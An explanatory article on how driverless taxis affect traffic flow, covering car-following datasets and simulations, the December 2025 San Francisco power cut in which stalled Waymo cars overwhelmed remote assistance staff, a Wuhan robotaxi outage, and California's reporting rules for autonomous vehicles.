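Driverless taxis steer, brake and find their own routes on ordinary streets, so they provide evidence that models and test tracks can't. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 of them in the United States in March 2026. The evidence so far consists of recordings of how such cars follow the car ahead and reports of times when many of them stopped at once.

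### How they follow the car ahead

Most estimates use sensor recordings that the companies released from their own cars. *FollowNet* (2023), a collection of car-following data for testing models, has 1,440 events from an early Waymo dataset. Each Waymo scene lasts 20 seconds, so the events total at most eight hours of driving. The collection also draws on a larger Lyft dataset, which has more than 170,000 scenes of an automated car following a human-driven one or the reverse. *FollowNet* leaves out events with long periods of slow or stopped traffic, where waves would show up.

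A second Waymo dataset holds 103,354 scenes, each also 20 seconds long. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that Waymo has added no new driving since the first release in 2021, so most of the scenes show software from before that year. To check the data against newer cars, they filmed driverless taxis from a helicopter in Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023.

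In queues at traffic lights in Phoenix, driverless taxis crossed the line about 2 seconds after the human-driven car in front, with hardly any variation. That was quicker than any such case in Waymo's older dataset. An earlier study of three American intersections found similar intervals for human drivers, averaging 2.3 seconds for the second car in a queue and 1.9 for the sixth. Judging by Waymo's older data, driverless taxis hold up a queue, but newer ones may not. The Phoenix figure comes from only seven measurements, though, against 169 in Waymo's data.

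Zhang and colleagues also compared how cars brake to a stop behind another car. Five of the 38 stops in Phoenix looked very different from the 775 in the dataset, which had too few short gaps and too little hard braking. The software had changed between the two sets of recordings, and the cities were different. Waymo's processing may also matter, because it estimates a car's position at each moment from data recorded before and after that moment, which smooths out abrupt movements. A model fitted to the dataset could therefore make driverless cars look calmer than they are.

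Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, cut recordings of human-driven and automated cars into four-second pieces and fitted a standard car-following formula to each piece. They simulated traffic with different shares of automated cars. Automated cars reduced the flow at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and increased it at 20 and 30 metres per second. In most conditions, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify slow ripples. On a simulated ring road, bunched automated cars produced lasting waves that moved upstream.

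The amount of bunching depends on the share of automated cars, $P$, and a clustering measure, $O$. The chance that the car behind an automated one is also automated is $P + O(1-P)$. If 30% of cars are automated, this chance is 30% when they mix at random ($O = 0$) and 65% when $O$ is 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that bunched automated cars save road space, but here bunching also let each car's amplification compound that of the car ahead.

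This agrees with the tests of commercial cruise control, but it is weaker evidence. The cruise-control rule worked through earlier amplified ripples of about 21 seconds the most, and a four-second recording is too short to contain one. Lyu and colleagues therefore inferred the amplification from the formula they fitted, rather than observing it on the road. The Phoenix film doesn't show whether it happens either, because all the traffic around the driverless taxis was human-driven.

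### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

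Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Some signals are dark, but the cars have no notable trouble with them |
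| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, so some cars must have stalled more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both give the number of stops as the number of cars when they report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

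In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone retrieved it. Waymo's spokesperson counted 62 retrievals by the company's own crews or tow trucks and two more by first responders, while SFCTA reports at least 63 in total.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), issued three days after the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all the long stops had been at dark signals, fewer than one in four of these crossings would have included a long stop. The true share must be lower, because Waymo says some cars stopped for other reasons, including the congestion itself.

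SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders.

### Many copies of one cautious rule

Remote staff can look after a large fleet because cars don't usually need help at the same time. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for its 3,000 cars.

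Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each request help once every 100 minutes on average, for a total of 8 requests a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests in any minute is rarely far from 8, and staff who can answer 20 a minute almost always keep up. Then traffic signals fail across the city, and each car sends a request after every 32 minutes of driving. The total rises to 25 a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once it holds 160 cars and the other 640 send 20 requests a minute between them. Each car that requests help then waits eight minutes for an answer, and it may be stopped in an intersection. If each car had sent a request every 40 minutes, the staff would just have kept up.

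The jam in San Francisco therefore had a different cause from a stop-and-go wave, which forms only when traffic is dense enough for each driver to disturb the one behind. These cars could be kilometres apart and still stop for the same reason, because they ran the same software, met the same event and depended on the same staff. Longer gaps or smoother braking would have made no difference. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but each decides alone, usually within seconds, and some are bolder than others.

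The caution was reasonable for any single car. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Relying on such checks gets riskier as the fleet grows, unless the staff grows with it or the cars need help less often.

Stopped cars also got in one another's way. A witness told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He notes that staff may have to release particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. If three cars are in line and the last one gets its answer from staff first, none of them moves.

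Smith considered another explanation, that the cars had lost contact with the staff altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut took down cellular networks as well as traffic signals. In its filing, Waymo blames the surge in requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Outsiders can't check this without the company's records of when each request was sent and answered.

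Varga warned that a central authority directing every car would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Waymo's cars made nearly all their own decisions, but they shared one group of helpers, which created the same weakness.

Waymo has since changed its cars and staffing. It can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region don't need to contact staff at dark signals, the company's director of product management told a city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alarm also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking the region should remove the queue in a similar power cut, but it would help less in an event that nobody has thought to mark. If the marking were wrong, every car in the region would act on the same mistake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises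 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

### Other blockages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's service, stopped on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m., and a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some passengers were stuck on an expressway. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. Police reported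 no injuries.

In Wuhan the cars' own system failed, while in San Francisco the trouble began with the city's power supply. Stopping is safe for one car on a quiet street, but in both cities many cars stopped at the same time and blocked traffic.

After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. The crowd had caused the congestion, and the dead cars made it worse.

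On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the reasons were repeated intrusions into construction zones and a video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The reports describe a danger to people but no congestion. The ban still limits the evidence on traffic, because stop-and-go waves are mostly a freeway problem. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and for now it offers none.

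### What regulators could find out

No published investigation appears to have traced a stop-and-go wave on a public road to driverless cars reacting to one another. The closest case is in a video linked in Wang's report on the San Francisco hearing. Two Waymos seem to have touched each other on a residential street, and a third seems to have stopped because of them. The three cars blocked the road, but no disturbance grew from car to car, as it would in a stop-and-go wave.

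No one has measured how much the stalled cars added to the congestion in San Francisco. Waymo says the main cause of the gridlock was the traffic signals that lost power, which is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic. A fair estimate would compare congestion at blacked-out intersections with and without stalled Waymos.

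California already collects some of the data needed for this. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report every stop of two minutes or more during passenger service in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Each report gives the car's identity and coordinates, the start and end times, whether the car blocked a lane or an intersection, and how the stop ended. An analyst could search these reports for driverless cars that stopped close together, within minutes of each other, and check whether the first had trapped the others.

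The reports can't show a wave because they leave out routine stops, such as giving way to another road user, and a car in a wave usually stops for seconds and drives off without help. San Francisco's agencies had suggested that reports of every request for remote assistance could be useful. Those would have shown the 5 p.m. surge directly, but the commission settled on reports of stoppages.

Access to data is a further obstacle. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first refused to give the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets. The company published the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports confidential.

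California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces further rules, adopted in April, that require companies to report hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. If those reports include exact times and places, several driverless cars braking hard one after another in the same lane would be a sign of a growing disturbance. The reports would still not show how the disturbance began, because the first cars in the line slowed only gently in the American cruise-control test.

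The same rules let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. This should keep the cars away from fires and ambulances. But because a whole fleet gets the same instruction at once, many cars could end up on the same few streets.

Waymo probably already has recordings that could settle the question. Its cars' sensors log the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, so wherever several of its cars drive in a line, the company could measure whether a slowdown grows from one car to the next.
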